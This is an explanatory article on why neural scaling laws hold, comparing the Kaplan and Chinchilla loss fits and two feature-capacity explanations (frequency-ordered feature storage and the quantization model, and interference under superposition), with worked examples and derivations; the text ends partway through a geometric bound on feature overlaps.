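# Feature capacity as an explanation for neural scaling laws

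## Scaling laws, features and superposition

A neural scaling law is an empirical relation between a neural network's error after training and its scale, measured by its number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. For language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, the relation has held closely enough that developers use it to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. Nobody has settled why it holds. One family of explanations is based on a network's limited capacity for features, the properties of the input that it represents.

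### Test loss and power laws

The error here is the test loss, which is measured on text that was not used in training. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the test loss is the average over many positions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats.

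No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Many continuations of "my sister's name is" are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor could only assign each its true probability. The loss of that perfect predictor is the irreducible floor, L₀. A real model's loss above this floor is its reducible loss, the only part that can shrink with scale.

A power law for the reducible loss has the form

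reducible loss = A / N^α,

where N is some measure of size and A and α are constants. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope −α, which is why researchers plot scaling results on two logarithmic axes. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.6 nats and the floor is 1.8, so that 0.8 is reducible. With an exponent of 1, doubling the size halves the reducible part to 0.4, and the loss falls to 2.2. With an exponent of 1/3, doubling multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−1/3), about 0.79, and the loss falls only to about 2.43; halving the reducible part takes eight times the size. The gap widens quickly. A thousandfold increase in size cuts the reducible loss a thousandfold in the one case and tenfold in the other.

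### The exponents measured on language models

The laws that theorists try to explain date mostly from 2020 to 2024. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformer language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss fell as a power law, with an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters when data were plentiful, 0.095 for the number of tokens when the model was large, and 0.050 for training compute when they divided it well between parameters and tokens. Doubling the parameters thus lowered the loss by about 5%.

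These exponents describe the total loss, since the formula has no constant term for irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the entropy of language is above zero and that the line must eventually flatten, but they saw no sign of flattening in the range they tested.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. From over 400 models, between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, they fitted

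L(N, D) = L₀ + A / N^α_N + B / D^α_D,

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They reported a floor of 1.69 nats, a parameter exponent α_N of 0.34 and a data exponent α_D of 0.28. The parameter term stands for what a perfectly trained transformer of that size would still get wrong. The data term stands for the fact that real training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Researchers usually refer to the formula as the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and which outperformed the team's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, for the same compute.

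The published constants were partly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours and positions of the dots in one of the original plots. They got a floor of 1.82, an α_N of 0.348 and an α_D of 0.366, each exponent with a standard error of 0.02. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the main cause was in their fitting procedure, where they had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, and the optimiser stopped before it had converged. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also shifts the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The parameter exponent hardly changed in the refit, but the data exponent and the floor changed by far more than their error bars, so a theory that matches an α_D of 0.28 is partly matching a numerical error. The refitted law gives an optimum of about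 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

Much of the difference between the parameter exponents in the two studies, 0.076 and 0.35, comes from the floor, the irreducible part of the loss. With unlimited data, the refitted formula gives a slope for the total loss, floor included, of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, on either side of Kaplan's 0.076. The floor cannot be the whole explanation, since this slope changes with size, while Kaplan and colleagues reported a straight line over six orders of magnitude. The two groups also counted parameters differently, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the earlier study used one learning-rate schedule for all runs, which makes short runs look worse than they need to. Still, a theory that predicts how the reducible loss falls should be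 compared with 0.35, not 0.076.

The reducible loss also falls faster with compute. It falls as roughly the 0.18 power if one divides compute between parameters and tokens to minimise the loss predicted by the refitted formula, which is more than three times Kaplan's exponent for the total loss.

The additive Chinchilla form is an approximation that researchers are still revising. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula on losses from Farseer, a more recent family of language models, and reports that the new formula explains 99.8% of the variance and the Chinchilla form 99.5%. Both fit so well that there is still a good case for using the simpler Chinchilla form in theoretical work, but its exponents are not precise enough to report to three decimal places.

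### From parameters to width

Feature-based explanations concern a network's width, while the laws above concern its number of parameters. Converting between the two is simple but easy to get wrong.

A transformer carries each token through a stack of layers as a hidden vector of m numbers. The length of the vector, m, is the width, and the number of layers, ℓ, is the depth. In the standard design, each layer has four m × m matrices for attention, the operation that moves information between positions, and two matrices of size m × 4m for further processing at each position. That makes 4m² + 8m² parameters per layer, and so

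N ≈ 12 m² ℓ.

The count leaves out the embedding matrices, which turn tokens into vectors. The largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' table of model shapes has 40 layers and a width of 3,584. The formula gives 6.2 billion parameters for it, compared with the stated 6.8 billion. The smallest has 10 layers and a width of 640, and the formula gives 49 million, compared with the stated 73 million. The relative gap is larger for the small model because embeddings make up a much larger share of its parameters.

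If the parameter count N grows as the k-th power of width m, a loss that falls as N^(−α_N) also falls as m^(−kα_N), so the width exponent α_m is kα_N. The value of k is 2 if depth stays constant and 3 if depth grows in proportion to width, and real model families fall between the two. From the smallest to the largest model in that table, width grows by a factor of 5.6, depth by 4 and the parameter count by 93, so k is about 2.6. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, fitted k to the Chinchilla models as a whole and found 2.52. For four openly available families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) they found 2.51, with the wider models closer to 3. Multiplying 2.52 by an α_N of 0.35 gives a width exponent of 0.88.

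The choice of k matters when testing a theory that predicts an exact width exponent. A width exponent of 1 corresponds to a parameter exponent of 0.40 if k is 2.5 and 0.33 if k is 3. The measured parameter exponent, 0.35, lies between the two.

The conversion also treats the whole effect of extra parameters as an effect of width, a weakness that no choice of k fixes. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape matters little when N is fixed. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Since a network can trade width for depth over a wide range, depth must also help reduce the loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) accordingly gives width and depth separate terms, proportional to 1/m and 1/ℓ. When a family of models keeps the ratio of width to depth constant, m and ℓ both grow as the cube root of N, so both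 terms fall as N^(−1/3), and it is impossible to tell from that family's losses how much each contributes.

### Features, superposition and interference

Capacity explanations propose that a narrow network runs short of room for features. Plausible examples of features are that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog, but the term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tentatively defined features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron each, and they called this definition slightly circular. They also considered counting any function of the input, which would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and requiring that humans understand the property, which would exclude regularities that a network may pick up on but for which people have no concept. Nobody has a list of the features of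 language, so every theory that uses their number, n, has to assume it. Liu, Liu and Gore, for instance, use tokens as a stand-in for features when they turn to real models.

A linear representation assigns each feature a direction in the space of hidden vectors. If feature i is present with strength x_i and has direction W_i, the hidden vector is the sum of all the x_i W_i. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". To read a feature back, the next layer can take the dot product of the hidden vector with that feature's direction. The reading is exact when all the directions are perpendicular, but a space of m dimensions holds only m perpendicular directions.

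Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. For example, five features can be represented in two dimensions by five arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a common centre. Each feature is read by projecting onto its arrow. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, its own reading is 1. The two neighbouring features, 72 degrees away, have readings of 0.31 although they are absent, and the two on the far side, 144 degrees away, have readings of −0.81. These false readings are called interference.

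The network can remove much of this interference. Setting negative readings to zero removes the contribution of the far arrows. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading first removes that of the neighbours too, but it also reduces the true reading to 0.69. This method can fail when several features are present together. If both neighbours of an arrow are present and the arrow's own feature is absent, the neighbours' sum points along the arrow between them. The absent feature then reads 0.62 and the two present ones only 0.19 each, so no threshold can separate present features from absent ones. Superposition therefore causes little error when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and much more when they are not. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that settled into this pentagon when each of five features was absent nine times out of ten.

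The problem is less severe in a space of many dimensions than in the plane. Most directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular, and the number of directions that fit with every overlap below some small tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m. A language model with a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold far more features than that, each interfering slightly with the others.

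Whether a feature counts as represented depends on the decoder used to recover it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. In its example, two rare features share one dimension. Any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder that can cut off negative values recovers both almost perfectly if the features are rare enough. Overlap alone is therefore not enough to determine how much information a network has lost.

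A network with too few dimensions can either represent about m features cleanly and drop the others, which is weak superposition, or represent nearly all n with overlaps, which is strong superposition. Its errors should shrink as m grows in both cases, though for different reasons.

### Zipf's law

Which features a network can afford to drop depends on how often they occur, and in language frequencies are very unequal. Zipf's law is the observation that the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank: the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. The general form is

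p_i ∝ i^(−a),

where p_i is the frequency of the item with rank i and a is the frequency exponent. Zipf's law is the case a = 1, and a larger a means that frequency falls faster with rank. Liu and colleagues counted a million tokens for each combination of four tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and four text collections, and found an exponent close to 1 throughout. With 50,000 tokens that follow the law exactly, the thousand most common make up about two thirds of all text, and the other 49,000 share the remaining third. That tail is too large for a model to ignore and too thinly spread for it to learn quickly. Whether more abstract features, such as facts or grammatical patterns, have the same exponent as tokens is a separate matter that counting tokens cannot decide.

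### One straight line, several possible causes

Zipf's law is a power law, so the loss might get its shape from the data, but power laws can also arise in other ways. Kaplan and colleagues found one when they limited the size of the model and another when they trained a large model on too little text. They found a third when they stopped training early. The part of the loss due to unfinished training fell roughly as the number of steps to the power −0.76, which they attributed to the optimiser and the geometry of the loss. General mathematical arguments that don't involve features also yield power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues cite results under which both of their terms might fall with an exponent of 1/2, and they note that the measured exponents are lower.

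Ordinary training runs also mix these limits together. A language model typically sees each token once, so more data means more steps, and the data term of the Chinchilla law contains the effects of both. Wider models are usually deeper, so the parameter term likewise combines the effects of width and depth. A good fit on a log-log plot therefore doesn't show what sets the slope. It could be the room for features, if wider networks do better because they hold more features or hold them with less interference, or it could be the statistics of text or the dynamics of training.

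## The view that larger networks store more features, most frequent first

The simpler of the two capacity explanations corresponds to weak superposition. In this view, a network stores the most useful features, each with its own share of capacity, and leaves out the rest. It makes an error whenever a missing feature would have helped, and a larger network leaves out fewer features. How fast loss falls with network size depends on how common the missing features are.

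### The loss as a sum over missing features

Suppose that each input contains one of n features, that feature i occurs with frequency p_i, and that a network has room for m of them. A stored feature causes no error, and a missing one costs one unit of loss each time it occurs. The network then does best to store the m most frequent features, since swapping a stored feature for a more frequent missing one always lowers the loss. What remains is the total frequency of the features left out:

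reducible loss = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_n.

Let p_i = i^(−a) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. If n is very large and a is above 1, an integral approximates the sum:

reducible loss ≈ (1/Z) ∫_m^∞ x^(−a) dx = m^(−(a−1)) / ((a − 1) Z).

The width exponent α_m is therefore a − 1. It is one less than a because the features a wider network misses are rarer but still numerous. There are m features ranked between m and 2m, each with a frequency of roughly m^(−a), so together they contribute about m × m^(−a) = m^(−(a−1)) to the loss.

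With a = 1.5, Z is 2.61. The most common feature makes up 38% of all inputs and the hundredth only 0.04%. If a network stores the 100 most common features, 7.6% of inputs have a feature it doesn't store. That share falls to 3.8% with 400 features and 1.9% with 1,600. Quadrupling the width therefore only halves the loss, and cutting the loss tenfold requires a hundred times the width.

The power law disappears when a is 1 or less. The frequencies of infinitely many features cannot then add up to 1, so n has to be finite. At a = 1, the missing share is about ln(n/m) / ln n. For 50,000 features, an exact sum gives 34% missing with 1,000 stored, 22% with 4,000 and 10% with 16,000. Each quadrupling of the number stored removes about 12 percentage points rather than a fixed fraction of the missing share, so the line on a log-log plot bends downwards. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues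 trained, the loss under weak superposition followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a general theory of scaling on this sum. They conjectured that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, such as a fact or the ability to add numbers. They called these pieces quanta, after Planck's packets of energy, because a network has either learned one or it hasn't. They also assumed that networks learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies at which quanta help prediction follow a power law. If a network has learned the first K quanta, the tail sum gives a reducible loss proportional to K^(−(a−1)).

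The theory offers a way to explain how abilities could appear abruptly at a certain model size, as researchers had reported, while the loss averaged over all text fell smoothly. If each quantum arrives suddenly and there are very many of them, the small jumps average out to a smooth curve.

To get a law for parameters, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number learned, K, is then proportional to N, and α_N = a − 1. For data, they assumed that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains some threshold number of examples that use it. A set of D examples contains about D × p_i examples of quantum i, so the rarest quantum to pass the threshold has a frequency proportional to 1/D. Its rank grows as D^(1/a), and the loss falls with an exponent

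α_D = (a − 1) / a.

If a = 1.5, this gives an α_N of 0.5 and an α_D of 0.33. Marcus Hutter had derived the same data exponent in 2021 from a model in which a single occurrence is enough to learn a feature. The exponent also holds when each example is used only once in training, if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The power law still roughly holds under some changes to these assumptions. A network that lacks a quantum might instead guess tokens by their overall frequency, and its loss would then be higher on tokens that need a rare quantum than on tokens that need a common one. Michaud and colleagues showed that this adds a term with an extra factor of log K, which changes the slope only slightly when K is large.

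Eliminating a from the two exponents gives α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N), a prediction that can be tested without identifying the quanta. It implies that the data exponent is always the smaller one. Michaud and colleagues compared this relation with exponents from earlier studies and found the results too messy to settle the matter, though they noted that the Chinchilla exponents came slightly closer to it than to α_D = α_N. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later corrected the Chinchilla fit. With their α_N of 0.348, the relation predicts an α_D of 0.26, but their fitted value is 0.366, about five standard errors higher. Equal exponents now fit much better. This counts against the simple form of the theory, although the runs mix data and training steps, so they aren't a clean test.

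A given loss curve also implies different feature frequencies in the data depending on whether capacity is counted in hidden dimensions or parameters. The derivation at the start of this section gave each feature one dimension of the hidden vector, whereas the quantization model gives each quantum a fixed number of parameters. If the number of quanta is proportional to N, a measured α_N of 0.35 implies a frequency exponent of 1.35. If the number of features is proportional to the width, the corresponding α_m of 0.88 implies an exponent of 1.88.

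### Abrupt learning in multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task whose frequencies they could set. In multitask sparse parity, an input is a string of bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, indicating which of 500 subtasks applies. The next 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own three positions among those 100, and the network has to report whether the number of ones in them is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits reveals nothing about the answer. The frequency of the subtasks fell as a power of their rank, with an exponent a of 1.4.

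They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and varied the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million. On any single subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly once the network was large enough or had seen enough data. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The mean loss fell approximately as a power law, which shows that a smooth scaling curve can be the average of hundreds of abrupt ones.

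The slopes were further from the theory's predictions. When Michaud and colleagues varied a, the parameter exponent α_N was below the predicted a − 1 for small values of a and above it for large ones. They suspected that the size of a network affects its optimisation as well as its capacity. The exponent for training steps was too high throughout. At a = 1.4 the theory gives 0.29 and they measured 0.45. Part of the reason is that the time to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81, whereas the theory assumes −1. Using −0.81 in the formula raises the predicted exponent to 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. The list of only 500 subtasks probably steepens the curve further, because it cuts off the tail of rarer ones.

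The data exponent was also well above the prediction when a was small. Michaud and colleagues plausibly attributed this to stopping each run at its lowest test loss, before the network had learned every subtask it eventually would. When they also counted the subtasks learned later, the number did grow roughly as D^(1/a). The counting argument for data therefore matched the experiments better than the loss exponents derived from it did.

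The original theory also assumed that networks learn quanta one by one, without deriving this from the training dynamics. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) addressed this gap for the same task. It represented each skill by a function orthogonal to all the others, with frequencies that follow a power law, which made the model simple enough to solve. The solution connects the emergence of individual skills with scaling in training time, data and model size. This strengthens the case for the mechanism in tasks made of independent skills, but leaves open whether language is such a task.

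### The search for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of seven Pythia language models on about 10 million individual tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as it would if predicting the token depended on a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes.

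Michaud and colleagues called these tokens polygenic, a term from genetics, because several quanta might each contribute a little to the prediction. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a token can depend on any number of quanta, gradual improvement is compatible with many small jumps or with none. The sharp drops don't settle the question either, because with only one training run per model size, some of them may be noise. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They said that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and conceded that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

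Michaud and colleagues also tried to identify quanta directly from gradients. A gradient specifies how each parameter should change to improve a given prediction. If a model uses the same internal machinery for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. They computed gradients for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with high confidence, and grouped the tokens by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model continued a sequence of numbers. In most of the others, it predicted the same token each time, but usually for a coherent reason.

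If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the frequency law. The mean loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, so a should be 1.083. The largest model was excluded because it was off the trend. From the groups ranked 100 to 1,000, they measured a to be about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and considered the two values compatible.

This is weak support, for two reasons. When Michaud and colleagues applied the same procedure to multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, they got about 1.1, so the method's error can be larger than the discrepancy it needs to resolve. The expected value is also questionable, because 0.083 is an exponent for the total loss, not the reducible loss. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, the expected a is 1.35 rather than 1.08, and the measured 1.24 agrees with that just as well, so the method cannot distinguish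 a parameter exponent of 0.08 from one of 0.35.

Michaud and colleagues also had reservations about the theory. It treats quanta as independent, although some skills presumably build on others. In the theory, extra parameters only add capacity, whereas in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data.

### Several limits at once

Later work has kept the tail sum but changed what determines where the tail begins. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) replace quanta with "patterns" that can be partly learned. The reducible loss is the sum of p_k q_k, where q_k ranges from 0 for a fully learned pattern to 1 for one not learned at all. They assume that q_k rises with rank and switches from near 0 to near 1 around some rank k*, the frontier. The loss is then proportional to k*^(−(a−1)), and a separate rule for each resource determines how far it pushes the frontier.

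The data rule is the one derived above, in which k* grows as D^(1/a). It worked well in their test of a small network learning to reproduce 1,000 unrelated tokens. For frequency exponents from 1.3 to 2.1, the theory predicts data exponents from 0.23 to 0.52, and they measured 0.24 to 0.55. For training steps, they derive a frontier that grows as the number of steps to the power 1/(aβ), where β describes how strongly training favours frequent patterns.

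Zou and colleagues assume that k* grows as N^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, which makes α_N equal to γ(a − 1). They cite theorems showing that the number of arbitrary patterns a network can fit grows in proportion to its parameters, which would make γ equal to 1. They leave γ free to allow for redundancy in the architecture and inefficient training. Because γ is free, the loss curve alone is not enough to test the theory. For example, an α_N of 0.35 fits any a of 1.35 or more, given a suitable γ.

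In their experiment the frontier grew as the 0.53 power of the hidden width, and the network's parameter count is proportional to that width. Capacity may not have been the limit, though. Training stopped after 10,000 steps of 64 examples, and with a = 1.5 the rarest of the 1,000 tokens would have appeared only about eight times by then. A wide network may have had room for tokens that appeared too rarely for it to learn.

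The proof has a gap that affects the whole approach. Zou and colleagues count a pattern as learned if its error is below a fixed tolerance, then ignore what these small errors add to the loss. But learned patterns are the most frequent ones, so small errors on them can add up. If those errors shrink more slowly than the tail of missing patterns, they determine the slope instead of the tail.

The Chinchilla formula has separate, additive terms for parameters and data, so it predicts that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. Under the quantization model, extra data should help a small model less, because a small model has no room for the rare skills that the data would teach it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 combinations of model size and data, with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and 100 to 400 million distinct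 tokens. The models made several passes over their data, and Xu and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each combination. The gap in loss between the smaller datasets and the largest one widened as the models grew, contrary to the additive formula.

They then fitted a joint law that Michaud had derived from the quantization model in a later essay:

L = L₀ + (A/N + B/D^(1/a))^(a−1),

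where D is the number of distinct tokens. The expression in brackets is proportional to one over the number of quanta learned. With unlimited data this reduces to the parameter law, and with unlimited parameters to the data law. It has four fitted constants to Chinchilla's five, and yet its typical error was less than half as large, 0.0125 against 0.0265.

Xu and colleagues also proposed a version with one more constant, ρ, called SoftQ:

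L = L₀ + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/a))^((a−1)/ρ).

The constant ρ sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other. If ρ equals a − 1, the two terms add, as in the Chinchilla formula. If ρ is very large, only the tighter limit matters, which is how Zou and colleagues combine their frontiers. SoftQ reduced the error to 0.0080. When Xu and colleagues fitted the laws without the 400-million-token runs and then predicted those runs, SoftQ was off by 0.006, the simpler quanta law by 0.015 and the Chinchilla formula by 0.031.

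These results are good evidence that parameters and data interact as the theory suggests, at least when models reuse a small data set. They are much weaker evidence about feature frequencies. For an infinitely large model, the SoftQ fit has a data exponent of 0.125, which corresponds to an a of about 1.14 and an α_N of 0.14. It also has a floor of 0.31, far below the 1.82 nats of the refitted Chinchilla law. The differences in text and tokenizer are hardly enough to explain this gap. Because the data budgets differ only by a factor of four, a smaller exponent can compensate for a lower floor in the fit, so the fitted a is unreliable.

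### Random embeddings that overlap

All these theories assume that features take up separate shares of capacity. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyse a case in which features overlap and their frequencies still determine the loss.

A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. For a vocabulary of n tokens, an unrestricted bigram model is a table with n rows, each listing the probability of every possible next token. Enoch and Dohmatob restrict the table by giving each token a fixed, random embedding of m numbers. Training adjusts only an m × n matrix that turns embeddings into predictions. When m is smaller than n, the embeddings overlap, so changing the prediction for one token also changes it for others.

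They assume that the token frequencies follow p_i ∝ i^(−a). They also assume that two independent draws of the token that follows a given token agree with the same probability c, whichever token it is. The loss is the squared error, and the quantity of interest is the regret: how much worse the best restricted fit does than the best unrestricted table on the same sample. Optimisation plays no part, since they solve for the best fit directly. For a sample of D token pairs in which S different tokens occur as the current token, and a width m below S, they find

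regret ≈ c m ν + (1 − c)(S − m) / D.

The capacity term, c m ν, depends on the frequencies through the number ν, which solves

m = Σ p_i / (p_i + ν).

The sum runs over the vocabulary and, for a finite sample, uses the observed frequencies instead of the true ones. Each fraction p_i / (p_i + ν) is the share of token i's prediction that the restricted model captures, and these shares must add up to m. The share is close to 1 for tokens with frequencies far above ν and falls to roughly p_i / ν, which is close to 0, for tokens with frequencies far below it. The capacity term is c times the sum of all token frequencies, each weighted by the share the model fails to capture, which makes it a tail sum with a gradual cutoff.

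Token frequencies matter here because they affect how the error from overlapping embeddings is divided among the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the same embedding and one occurs nine times as often as the other. The model has to make the same prediction for both. The average squared error is lowest when that prediction is the frequency-weighted average of the two correct predictions, which is nine tenths of the way towards the frequent token's. The prediction is then off by a tenth of the distance between the two correct predictions for the frequent token, and by nine tenths for the rare one. The embeddings are random and don't depend on frequency, but the trained matrix fits frequent tokens more accurately because errors on them add more to the loss.

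The finite-sample term, (1 − c)(S − m) / D, arises because the observed frequencies of next tokens in a finite sample deviate from the true ones by chance. The unrestricted table reproduces these deviations, while a narrow model has too little room to do so. The regret includes the resulting difference in fit to the sample, even though failing to reproduce the deviations would not be a shortcoming on new text. The term therefore does not measure a difference in test loss. Both this term and the capacity term vanish when m reaches S. For a fixed vocabulary, the finite-sample term shrinks as the sample grows, while the capacity term remains.

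How the capacity term depends on width changes at a = 1:

- If a is above 1, it falls as m^(−(a−1)), as long as the width is small compared with the vocabulary.
- If a equals 1 and the width is small compared with the vocabulary, it is about c ln(n/m) / ln n. A width equal to the square root of the vocabulary size loses half of what the full table gains, however large the vocabulary.
- If a is below 1, it stays close to c as the vocabulary grows, unless the width grows in proportion. A model that is narrow compared with its vocabulary gains almost nothing.

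The result for a above 1 can be compared directly with separate storage: with a = 1.5, Enoch and Dohmatob's formula gives a lost share of 1.44 m^(−1/2), while the plain tail sum for separate storage gives 0.77 m^(−1/2). Overlap makes the loss 1.9 times as large but leaves the exponent unchanged. A model with overlap therefore needs about 3.5 times the width to reach the same loss.

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti had reached the same exponent in 2024, in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*. An associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of items as products of their embeddings, so that multiplying the matrix by one item's embedding retrieves the other item. According to Enoch and Dohmatob, that work also used random embeddings and compared ways of storing the pairs. It measured retrieval error instead of squared error, and its main results for an unlimited vocabulary cover only a >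 1. In that range, retrieval error falls as m^(−(a−1)) with width and as D^(−(a−1)/a) with data. The quantization model has the same data exponent.

Enoch and Dohmatob tested their formula on two text datasets. WikiText-2 has about 2 million tokens, a vocabulary of 33,277 and a fitted value of a = 0.935. OpenWebText has 2.1 billion tokens, a vocabulary of 50,257 and a = 0.944. They took subsets with smaller vocabularies, varied the width and trained each model to convergence. The measured curves closely followed the predicted ones on both datasets, even though real token frequencies deviate from a power law at both ends and c varies between tokens.

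The agreement confirms that the analysis holds despite the irregularities of real text. It is not evidence about transformers, since Enoch and Dohmatob trained the same model they had analysed. The experiments also could not test the power law on real text, because both exponents are below 1. Enoch and Dohmatob suggest that their formulas for a of 1 or less better match the laws of Kaplan and colleagues, but for narrow models those formulas give a logarithm or a constant, not a power law. Realistic sizes are also far from the limit for a below 1. With an a of 0.944 and a vocabulary of 50,257, the 224 most frequent tokens still make up about 45% of the text, so a narrow model gains considerably more than the limit implies.

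The fixed embeddings are the most restrictive assumption. Training a language model also adjusts its embeddings, which can spread the features out so that they overlap less. Enoch and Dohmatob leave learned embeddings to future work.

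## The view that features overlap and interference shrinks with width

A network that learns its embeddings can control how much its features overlap. The other capacity explanation assumes that such a network is in strong superposition, so most of its errors come from interference. Interference weakens as the network gets wider, because the same set of directions can be closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. Liu and colleagues, who worked out this explanation in 2025, argue that it gives a width exponent α_m of 1 for a wide range of feature frequencies.

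### The toy model

Liu and colleagues took their network from Elhage and colleagues, who had built it to study superposition in a setting simple enough to understand fully. The input is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. Elhage and colleagues first used a linear readout and found that the network stored only the m most important features, because storing another would have added more error through interference than it removed. They then added a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. With a negative bias, the ReLU can remove much of the interference between sparse features, as in the pentagon. As Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the networks stored more of them in superposition.

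Liu and colleagues kept this network and changed the data. Elhage and colleagues had usually given all features the same frequency and weighted their errors by importance. Liu and colleagues weighted all errors equally and varied the frequencies. In their data, the strength of feature i is

x_i = u_i v_i,

where u_i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, and v_i is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Features occur independently of one another. The average number of active features, E, is the sum of all the p_i, and in most of the experiments it was 1.

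The network has an n × m matrix W and a list b of n biases. Row i of the matrix, W_i, is the direction of feature i. The network computes

h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b).

It thus reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with W_i, adding the bias b_i and applying the ReLU. The loss is the squared error, added up over all n features and averaged over inputs:

L = ⟨‖y − x‖²⟩.

The average of v² is 4/3, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 4E/3, or 1.33 when E is 1. Each feature that a network ignores adds 4p_i/3 to the loss. The loss has no irreducible floor because the data contain no noise, and the training program generates new inputs at every step, so width is the only limit on a fully trained network.

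### Controlling the degree of superposition

The frequency and sparsity of the features normally affect how much superposition a network learns. That makes it hard to tell whether a change in the scaling exponent comes from the data or from the superposition. Liu and colleagues separated the two with a modified form of weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In addition to the usual update that reduces the loss, they changed each row of W as follows:

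- if γ ≥ 0, W_i becomes W_i − ηγ W_i;
- if γ < 0, W_i becomes W_i − ηγ W_i (1/‖W_i‖ − 1).

Here η is the learning rate and γ sets the strength of the decay. A positive γ shrinks every row. The rows of frequent features can recover, because those features contribute a lot to the loss, but the rows of rare features tend to shrink to zero. A negative γ pushes the length of every row towards 1, which keeps rare features from disappearing. With ηγ = −0.01, for example, a row of length 0.5 grows to 0.505, while a row longer than 1 shrinks. The decay changes only the lengths of the rows, so their directions still depend on the loss.

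After training, most rows had a length close to 0 or close to 1. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a feature as represented if its row was longer than 1/2, and measured superposition by the fraction of features that met this condition:

φ_½ = (number of features with ‖W_i‖ > 1/2) / n.

φ_½ is about m/n under weak superposition and close to 1 under strong superposition. Changing γ moved the networks from one regime to the other for every set of frequencies tested, so the two regimes could be compared on the same data and at the same width. The networks with stronger superposition had lower loss. Pushing the rows towards length 1 therefore did not hurt performance, but it is still unclear whether ordinary training would have led to the same result.

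### How small overlaps can be

The prediction of an exponent of 1 starts from geometry. If n unit vectors share an m-dimensional space and n is larger than m, their overlaps cannot all be zero, and there is a formula for how small they can be on average. Shi and colleagues give a short proof.

Write the overlaps into an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is W_i · W_j. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues of the matrix add up to n. Because the directions lie in only m dimensions, at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. If m numbers have to add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to n/m, and that smallest sum is n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves

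Σ_(i≠j) (W_i · W_j)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m.

There are n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal, so

mean squared overlap ≥ κ² = (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

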